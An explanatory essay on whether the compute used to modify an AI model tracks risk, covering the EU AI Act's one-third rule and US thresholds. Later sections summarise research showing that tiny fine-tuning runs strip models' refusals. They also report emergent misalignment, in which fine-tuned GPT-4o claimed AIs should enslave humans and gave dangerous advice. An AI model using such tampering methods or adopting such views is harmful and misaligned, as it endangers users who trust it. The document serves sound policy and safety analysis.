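# Does the Training Compute Spent on Modifying an AI Model Track the Risk the Modification Creates?

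## What it means to modify a trained model, and what a legal trigger is for

Most organisations that use a large AI model adapt one that a company such as Meta, OpenAI or Google has already trained. They may want it to answer medical questions or write in a house style, and occasionally they want it to stop refusing requests. Laws on AI place most of their duties on the original developers, so lawmakers have had to decide when someone who modifies a model should take on duties too. In the EU, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this question under the AI Act, and their main test is how much computation the modification used. It is open to dispute whether that amount has much to do with how dangerous the modification is.

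The answer affects many downstream modifiers, the people and firms who change a model that somebody else developed. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, put the number of modifiers in the thousands and rising. Hugging Face, a public repository, reportedly held over 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently altered copies of earlier ones.

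### Weights, training and the arithmetic of compute

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 research article from the AI company Thinking Machines, the leading models now have over a trillion weights, and their developers train them on tens of trillions of tokens.

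Training is the process that sets the weights. The computer runs a passage through the model (the forward pass), compares the prediction with the token that really came next, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and then nudges the weights so that the error shrinks. It does this over and over. The steps are so uniform that their cost is easy to estimate, and the usual estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the computer must work out how the error depends on each layer's inputs and also how it depends on each weight. That gives 6 operations per weight per token, and for a whole training run:

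C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, the multiplications and additions just described), P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025) gives developers the same formula with worked examples. In one, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula 6 × P × D is an approximation that leaves out the compute used to relate tokens to one another across a long text. Researchers usually drop this term, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their texts were only 1,024 tokens long, which is short relative to the width of their models' layers. For very long texts, the formula underestimates the training compute.

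The same arithmetic applies to a modification. Suppose someone trains that 3.8-billion-parameter model further on 10 million tokens, about the length of eighty novels. This uses 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 10^7, or roughly 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP, which is three millionths of the original training compute. The number of parameters appears in both figures and cancels, so the ratio is simply 10 million tokens over 3.3 trillion. An ordinary round of further training therefore uses the same share of the original compute as its share of the original data, whatever the new text is about.

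### The main ways of changing a model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are requests paired with the answers the modifier wants, and training makes the model more likely to give those answers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged. It adds a correction to each grid of weights W by multiplying two thin matrices, B and A, so the model runs on W + γBA, where γ is a constant. Training changes only B and A. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 17 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the number in the grid. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, *LoRA* (2021) reported 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning and a third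 of the memory.

LoRA reduces compute much less than it reduces the number of weights being trained. Each token still has to go forward through the whole model, and the error signal has to come back through it. LoRA skips only the calculation of changes to W itself, so Thinking Machines calculates that it needs slightly more than two-thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning. The larger saving is in hardware. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, whereas LoRA needs only slightly more hardware than running it. In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA applied to all the model's layers matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It did worse when the dataset held more information than the thin matrices could store and, in some settings, when each weight update used many examples.

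Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes additional forward passes before the weights change, so 6 × P × D counts only part of the compute used.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. In a short training run, the student can pick up some of the capabilities that the teacher's developer needed far more compute to produce. Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models arithmetically, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across the models. A merge uses no training tokens, so D is zero and the formula returns zero.

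People disagree about what counts as modifying a model. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* arranges modification techniques on a scale from careful prompting to distillation. Williams and colleagues also count scaffolding, the software around a model that structures its reasoning or lets it act as an agent. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, excludes prompts and scaffolding because neither changes the underlying model. A compute test leads to the same result by default, since a prompt uses no training compute.

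### How a modification raises risk

A modifier can make a model more dangerous by making it better at something harmful, or by weakening whatever kept it from helping with harm. Williams and colleagues treat these as the two basic routes, and add that a modifier may do either by accident.

The distinction behind them is between capability and propensity. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do, including whether it refuses harmful requests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest. More capability generally helps with any task that calls for it, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026)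 therefore gives each test item a range on a scale from −3 to +3 within which a system's tendency leads to the right choice. Refusal seems to fit this pattern, since a model can refuse so much that it is useless or so little that it helps with harmful requests.

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a system's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. For example, suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons. Fine-tuning can override that training with little compute, and it doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry because the knowledge is already in the weights.

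Similarly, a model can have skills it doesn't show. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is possessing a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Elicitation means getting a model to show the capabilities it has. It makes the capability route harder to reason about, because a model that scores higher after fine-tuning may have learned something new or may only have begun to use what it had. Learning something new probably takes a lot of data, while bringing out existing knowledge might take very little. Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, which is some reason to think that large gains in ability require substantial compute. However, Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of ways to improve finished models, in which most techniques raised benchmark scores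 by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Benchmark scores don't directly measure dangerous abilities, but the finding makes it hard to assume that a capability gain must take a lot of compute.

The harm from a modification also depends on facts outside the modification itself. Removing the refusals from a weak model that could never have given useful instructions for a weapon changes little, but removing them from one of the most capable models could have serious consequences. Williams and colleagues think the original model's capability should count for this reason, though they allow that a less advanced model could become a threat if someone enhanced it enough. Access also matters. A hospital might run a modified model on a locked server for a dozen pathologists, while a hobbyist posts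 identical weights for anyone to download. Both would have used the same amount of compute.

A count in FLOP partly reflects the original model's size, because training on the same data takes a hundred times as much compute when the model has a hundred times as many weights. Dividing the count by the original training compute removes this link to size, through the cancellation shown earlier. Neither measure reflects who can get hold of the modified model.

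Williams and colleagues call verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce" and suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. So the case for regulating modifiers rests largely on the harm that modified models could cause.

### What a trigger decides

A trigger is a fact that, once established, places legal duties on a modifier. Williams and colleagues list possible duties: registering with an authority, documenting the change, testing the modified model, restoring safeguards, reporting incidents and keeping internal policies. Under the AI Act, a modifier who meets the trigger becomes a "provider". For most models, according to the European Commission, this mainly means documenting the modification, adopting a copyright policy for the new training data and publishing a summary of that data. If the original was a systemic-risk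 model (one whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models), the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties of assessing and reducing the risks.

None of these provider duties apply below the threshold, which is why Hacker and Holweg treat the point at which a change becomes "significant" as pivotal. The developer and the modifier both shape the finished model's behaviour, and the threshold determines how they divide responsibility for it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses that operators must anticipate which changes will bring new obligations, and finds this harder for general-purpose models, whose intended purpose is less clear. A modifier can plan how much compute to use before starting, but can observe a change in behaviour only once the work is finished.

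The Commission's underlying standard is a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because such a change is hard to measure, the Commission uses training compute, which is easier to measure, as a proxy. It presumes a significant change when the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

### What it would mean for compute to track risk

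Training compute became a proxy for risk because it helps predict capability. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises. Their fitted curve implies that ten times the compute, used efficiently, cuts the error by about 11%. Policymakers reasonably assume that more capable models can do more damage. But the curve describes models trained from scratch on general text, not short runs on hand-picked data. It also doesn't predict whether a model will refuse harmful requests.

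Proxies of this sort can flag harmless changes and miss dangerous ones. If a town inspected only home renovations costing more than £20,000, it would inspect an expensive marble kitchen but not the work of a homeowner who knocked out a load-bearing wall with a hired sledgehammer.

The wall is an example of a miss, a dangerous change that the trigger lets through, and the kitchen is an example of a false alarm, a harmless change that the trigger catches. For compute to track risk, riskier modifications should usually use more compute, and some threshold should produce few misses and few false alarms. The second condition is much harder to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 modifications in a year, of which 20 are dangerous, and that a compute threshold catches 10, of which 2 are dangerous. Picking 10 at random would catch 0.2 dangerous ones on average, so the threshold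 does ten times better than chance, and compute is clearly correlated with risk. But the threshold still misses 18 of the 20 dangerous modifications. It also classifies fewer modifications correctly overall (974) than a rule that catches nothing would (980).

Lowering the compute threshold catches more dangerous modifications, but also more harmless ones. If both kinds use little compute, no threshold will separate them well. How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss depends on what the trigger requires. An unnecessary page of documentation is a nuisance, but an unnecessary programme of safety testing could put a small company out of business. A threshold that is tolerable for documentation may therefore be a bad choice for testing.

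A trigger also needs to do more than track risk. Williams and colleagues want a criterion to be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game and not overly inclusive. They rate compute as relatively easy to measure but somewhat gameable, since a modifier can stay just below the threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that only experiments can show whether compute is a good proxy. They propose taking one method of modification at a time, systematically varying its compute and data across several models, measuring how far each model's abilities shift, and setting a threshold only if compute predicts the shift.

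## How current rules count the compute of a modification

The European Commission published the one-third rule for modifiers in its guidelines of 18 July 2025. Applying the rule takes some care because the Commission counts compute in two ways and modifiers often don't know how much compute the original training used.

### The standard behind the fraction

No article of the AI Act sets out when modifying a model makes the modifier a provider. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, mentions that developers may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one. The European Commission filled the gap by drawing on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission's standard is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and any one of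 these is enough. As worded, the standard would cover a change that greatly raised a model's systemic risk without changing its capabilities.

At the next step, the Commission uses compute as an "indicative criterion" for a significant change. It isn't clear what exceptions the word "indicative" allows. The Commission also has an indicative criterion for whether a model is general-purpose at all, which is training compute above 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. For that criterion, it says exceptions can run both ways. A model above the figure that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model below it may be, if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The part of the guidelines on modifiers contains no such statement.

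The European Commission adds that its guidelines are not binding, that every case needs its own assessment, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But in its published answers to common questions, the Commission writes more firmly that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A lawyer could argue from the guidelines that a small training run with a large effect on systemic risk still meets the underlying standard, while a modifier who relied on the published answers would conclude that small runs are always exempt. The second reading seems more likely to prevail in practice, since the Commission also enforces the Act.

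The test applies only to people other than the original developer. When developers train their own models further, the European Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model, so they remain responsible for it however much compute they add. The modifier's identity is less clear when a company sends its data to a developer's fine-tuning service and never holds the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. This suggests many customers of fine-tuning services aren't modifiers.

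### A worked example

If a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the formula 6 × P × D puts the original training compute at 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose one modifier fine-tunes this model on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, in three passes through the set. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of AI models, multiplies the number of tokens by the number of passes. The Commission does the same in its own examples, where 61 billion tokens used 164 times count as about 10 trillion. D is therefore 3 million, and the modification uses 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP. This is one five-millionth of the original training compute and about 1.7 million times less than the threshold. The Commission's example calculations assume that a modern H100 chip achieves half of its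 peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip would finish the modification in about 42 minutes.

A second modifier trains the same model on another 6 trillion tokens of ordinary text. This uses 2.52 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the original compute, and crosses the threshold. At the same speed, a thousand chips would need about two months.

The model's size cancels here, as in any ordinary round of further training, so the one-third rule comes down to a limit on the amount of text:

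D(modification) > ⅓ × D(original)

Anyone who trains this model on more than 5 trillion tokens becomes a provider, and anyone who trains it on fewer does not.

The cancellation is deliberate, because the Commission wanted to treat large and small models equally. But it makes the threshold depend on how many tokens the original developer trained on, so similar models can have very different thresholds. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier could add up to 12 trillion tokens before becoming a provider. Another has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its modifier would become a provider after adding 1.1 trillion, about one eleventh as many.

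The ratio of tokens is also only approximate when the modifier changes the model's size or the training method. Someone who first cut the 70-billion-parameter model to 35 billion would need 10 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, because each token would take half as much compute. LoRA takes roughly two-thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning, so a modifier using it on the full-sized model could train on about 7.5 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. The person with 1,000 examples would be far below the threshold in either case.

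The Commission compares each modification with "the original model" but doesn't explain whether earlier modifications count when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose four companies each add 1.5 trillion tokens, each starting from the previous company's version. Together they add 6 trillion tokens, the same as the second modifier above, but each company uses only about 10% of the original compute. If earlier modifications don't count, none of the four companies becomes a provider.

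### When the original compute is unknown

Many developers do not publish how much text they trained on, so the Commission provides a fallback threshold for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other model.

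The fallbacks are usually much stricter than the main rule. The 70-billion-parameter model used less than 10^25 FLOP, so without a special designation it is not a systemic-risk model and the lower fallback applies. A modifier who didn't know the size of the original dataset would reach the fallback threshold after about 79 billion tokens, instead of 5 trillion under the main rule. That makes the threshold 63 times lower for the same model and modification. For a systemic-risk model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the fallback threshold would be ten times lower than the main one.

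This happens because 10^23 and 10^25 are the minimum amounts of compute at which the Commission normally places a model in each class, and most models in a class used more than the minimum. A modifier with a large project therefore has good reason to press the developer for the actual figure. Still, even the lower fallback is about 26,000 times the compute of the run with 1,000 examples.

The consultation draft of the guidelines relied more on an absolute figure. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the draft would have presumed that modifiers were providers of systemic-risk models once they used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office, which oversees these rules within the Commission, assumed at the time that no existing modification was that large. In the final text, the Commission still expects few modifications to meet its criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

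### What goes into the count

The annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For a model that is not a systemic-risk model, training compute means only the operations that directly contribute to updating its weights. For a systemic-risk model, or when someone is assessing whether a model is one, it means the cumulative amount, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The European Commission then lists what this broader count includes and excludes.

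| Compute used for | Part of the cumulative count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later thrown away | Yes |
| Training the models whose weights go into a merge | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
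| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
| Experiments that contribute only through what the staff learned | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Parts of this list follow industry practice. *Measuring Training Compute*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, also leaves out discarded versions of a model and calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory.

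Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Suppose the first modifier had the 70-billion-parameter model write 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, then kept the best 1,000 for training. At 2 operations per weight per token, generating all 10,000 takes 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, more than the 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP used for the fine-tuning itself. If the Commission had designated the model as a systemic-risk model, the compute for all 10,000 answers would count, and the modification would total 2.66 × 10^18 FLOP. Otherwise, the compute for the answers wouldn't count, because generating them doesn't directly update any weights, and the total would stay at 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP.

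The same distinction could affect whether to count the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which the Commission's list does not mention. The cumulative count seems to include it, because the attempts resemble private synthetic data, but a modifier using the narrower count could argue for leaving it out.

The rules count all the compute used to train the original models when they are merged, but not when a model is distilled, even though both methods pass on what another model learned. If a developer spends 10^26 FLOP training a teacher, none of that counts towards a student trained on the teacher's answers. The compute used to generate the answers does count, provided that the answers are private and the cumulative count applies. Merging two separately trained models like the 70-billion-parameter one gives a cumulative total of 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which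 is above the 10^25 threshold for systemic-risk models, even though the merge itself involves no training.

Whether the person who made that merge becomes a provider depends on what the one-third rule counts as compute "used for the modification", and the guidelines support two readings. If the second model's original training counts, the merge used 100% of the original compute and easily crosses the threshold. If only new training counts, the merge used none and stays below it.

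There is a similar gap for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and someone else adds 2.2 × 10^24. The modification is 27.5% of the original, so under the one-third rule the modifier isn't a provider. But the total is now 1.02 × 10^25, and the Act presumes that a model above 10^25 has the capabilities of a systemic-risk model. The Commission explains what happens when someone modifies a model that already has this status, but not what happens when the modification takes the model over the threshold. This can occur with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

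### Estimating the number and reporting it

Modifiers can estimate compute in whatever way they like, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and they document their assumptions. Instead of using 6 × P × D, they can work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed the chips achieved. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a modifier who switches to faster, lower-precision arithmetic saves time and money but uses the same number of FLOP.

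A 30% margin is harmless for most fine-tuning, which is far below the threshold, but it can decide the outcome for modifications close to the threshold. If the developer reported 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model, the true figure might be anywhere between 4.4 and 8.2 × 10^24. The token limit for modifiers would then be between 3.5 and 6.5 trillion, and the modifier who added 6 trillion might or might not have crossed it.

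A modifier who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it or learning that they will meet it. In the notice, the modifier gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how they estimated it. They can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but must supply evidence. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to lift the classification, because it considers that a well-protected model still poses systemic risks, which the safeguards help the provider manage.

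Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

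### The 10^25 review and the state of the text in 2026

The one-third rule appears not to have changed in 2026. Well into that year, the Commission's page still gave the guidelines' publication date as 18 July 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also places them in 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, dates them to 2026, which might suggest a new version, but the 10^23 figure it reports is the one in the 2025 text. Its account of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that began to apply in July 2026, includes no change to the compute thresholds.

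The Act sets the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission can change it without new legislation. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology develops, and under Recital 111 the threshold should be a strong predictor of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

Pressure to use this power has been building. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on an update that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but gave lower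 priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

A higher threshold would affect modifiers too. The Commission defines the fallback for systemic-risk models as a third of the threshold, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would raise the fallback to 3.3 × 10^25. Some models would also lose their systemic-risk status, and people who modified them heavily would have only the lighter duties. The main test, a third of the original compute, would stay the same.

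### How American laws count

American lawmakers have mostly used absolute amounts of compute. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would also have covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. Because the fine-tuning threshold was fixed, it was 30% of the original compute for a model that had only just passed 10^26, which is close to the Commission's third, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27. Below the threshold, the original developer's duties would have extended to the fine-tuned copy.

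California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets no separate threshold for modifications. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A model already above 10^26 therefore remains a frontier model after even the smallest modification. The 70-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on over 220 trillion more tokens to become a frontier model.

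SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that a person has used, or intends to use, to train a model. The natural reading is that a company making small changes to someone else's frontier model is not a frontier developer and doesn't take on a frontier developer's duties. Frontier developers must report on substantially modified versions of their models, but the law doesn't specify how much compute makes a modification substantial.

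New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost of over $5 million. A relatively cheap distilled model could therefore fall under the law because its teacher was expensive to train, whereas the Commission doesn't count the teacher's training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 but kept the 10^26 figure.

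The federal government also used a threshold of 10^26 operations in its January 2025 export rule, which restricted the export of the weights of closed models trained with more than that amount. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The modifier who added 6 trillion tokens to the 70-billion-parameter model would become a provider in the EU, but the model's total compute would be 8.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the American threshold.

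## How little training removes a model's refusals

The modifier who trained on 1,000 examples used about 1.7 million times less compute than the one-third threshold. Researchers have weakened models' refusals with only 100 examples, none of them harmful. If refusals were the only thing keeping a model safe, this would be enough to show that compute fails as a test of risk. But a model that no longer refuses is only as dangerous as its abilities allow, and developers may be able to keep some abilities out of a model.

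### Refusals before and after fine-tuning

In the best-known study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) put 330 harmful requests to two chat models before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 grade the replies. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised its share of seriously harmful replies from 1.8% to 88.8%.

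They also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. A business might do the same to make a model better at following instructions. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies that were harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, the share rose from below 1% to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better.

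Newer models haven't proved more resistant. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 100 examples from Alpaca. The share of harmful replies rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in the Llama model and from 7.3% to 63.6% in the Qwen model. Extra safety training beforehand gave limited protection. In a version of the Llama model first trained on about 10,000 examples of refusals, the share rose from 0% to 59.6%.

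If each of the 100 examples had 200 tokens, five passes through the set came to 100,000 tokens, or about 4.8 × 10^15 FLOP for the Llama model. At the speed the Commission assumes, one H100 chip would finish the run in ten seconds. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the run would be 50 million times too small to meet the one-third rule.

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA and with 5,000 examples, so their Llama results allow a direct comparison of compute with outcome. The table shows compute relative to full fine-tuning on 100 examples and assumes that LoRA needs about 0.7 times as many operations. The last column shows the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

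| Fine-tuning | Relative compute | Harmful replies | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 0.7 | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Full, 100 examples | 1 | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 35 | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 50 | 71.2% | 28.0% |

Compute is a poor guide to these outcomes, and the training method mattered much more. LoRA on 5,000 examples used about 35 times as much compute as full fine-tuning on 100, but the LoRA model gave fewer harmful replies. More training did raise the rate of harmful replies under LoRA, but under full fine-tuning the rate was slightly lower after fifty times the compute.

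After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, though, the Llama model scored barely above the roughly 25% that guessing gets on MMLU. It would go along with a harmful request but probably not be much help. Even the run with 100 examples lowered its score by almost 14 points. These runs also changed the weights in larger steps than the official guidance for Llama-2 recommends, and Qi and colleagues found that larger steps generally weaken refusals more. A careful modifier would probably do less damage. Still, the Qwen model lost under 5 points on MMLU while its harmful replies rose by 56 points, so general damage can't fully explain the rise.

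Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals far more than reasoning in models that process speech. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 53 percentage points and lowered its reasoning score by only 5.

Fine-tuning doesn't always cause an accidental loss of safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) examined medical models that had already been released. Their makers were pursuing much the same goal, but the effects on safety differed. Medical fine-tuning had made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe, while UltraMedical had become consistently safer. For MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size.

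Most of this evidence comes from small models, and Guo and colleagues do not establish whether the largest ones lose their refusals as easily. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) deliberately tampered with 21 open models, five of which had added defences. All 21 became far more willing to help with harmful requests while losing little ability. Early tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

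### Why so little is enough

Each token in a model's reply depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "I can't" usually becomes a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" usually becomes an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mostly changes these opening words. Ordinary fine-tuning data consist of requests followed directly by answers, so every example teaches the model to begin by answering, even if the example doesn't mention a dangerous subject.

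Guo and colleagues examined what remains of safety training after fine-tuning by measuring how strongly each layer of the model favoured words of refusal or compliance as it processed harmful requests. In the fine-tuned model, the tendency towards refusal words still grew through the middle layers, but the tendency towards compliance words grew earlier and ended higher. Harmful requests still triggered some tendency to refuse, but it was no longer strong enough to determine the response.

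Two of their other experiments are weaker than they look. Making each reply begin with an apology cut harmful replies from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training, but it would probably also make the model refuse more harmless requests. They also copied the last layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original's preference for refusing. A high figure is unsurprising, because that state almost determines the next word.

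Their repair experiment is more convincing. Ten safety examples brought harmful replies back to 0% after the run with 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after a run with 5,000. It would be hard to teach a model which requests are harmful from scratch with only ten examples, so the knowledge had probably survived. The run that repairs a model is also as small as the run that damages it, so no compute test can distinguish them by counting FLOP.

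Researchers have offered other explanations, which may all be partly right. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites evidence that safety training depends on a small share of a model's weights. It also describes an effect called elasticity, in which further fine-tuning tends to pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour because the original training used so much more data than the safety training.

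Removing refusals is also simpler than adding a skill. Refusing or complying is roughly a single choice for each request, whereas a skill such as organic chemistry involves thousands of facts and procedures.

Developers may be able to make safety training less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a staged form of safety training that discourages unsafe words throughout a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the effect was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method. The resulting models were also better at resisting users who wrote the start of a harmful reply for them. This doesn't show that the models would keep refusing after further training.

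### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the reply contained a security flaw and gave no warning of it. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But it also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by claiming that AIs should enslave humans and by giving dangerous advice.

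They call this emergent misalignment. On selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models, so greater ability seems to make the problem worse.

Betley and colleagues also trained copies of the model in a very similar way on secure code, and others on the same insecure code but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching purposes. Neither group became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind a reply affects what the model learns, as well as the reply's content. At 500 tokens an example, 6,000 examples come to 3 million tokens a pass, which is about what the modifier with 1,000 examples used. The harmful and harmless versions used roughly the same amount of compute, so no compute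 threshold could separate them.

Other training data have produced the same effect. Betley and colleagues produced it by training on lists of numbers that a model had written under instructions to be evil, though mainly when the test questions were formatted like the training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

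Stopping training early doesn't seem to prevent a narrow task from changing a model's broader behaviour. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, copies trained on insecure code began to differ in their broader behaviour from copies trained on secure code after only about 40 updates to the weights, while they were still improving at the coding task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that taught the narrow task as well while producing clearly better behaviour elsewhere. They could use the original model's internal activity to partly predict which questions would draw bad answers after training, so the starting model has some influence on the result.

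The danger this adds is harder to estimate. The headline rates come from a few questions the researchers chose, and the misbehaviour is scattered and doesn't serve any consistent goal. Models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing explicitly harmful requests, so they would be of limited use to a criminal. The people at risk are more likely to be ordinary users who trust the model's advice. A modifier who checked only whether the model still refused would probably miss the problem.

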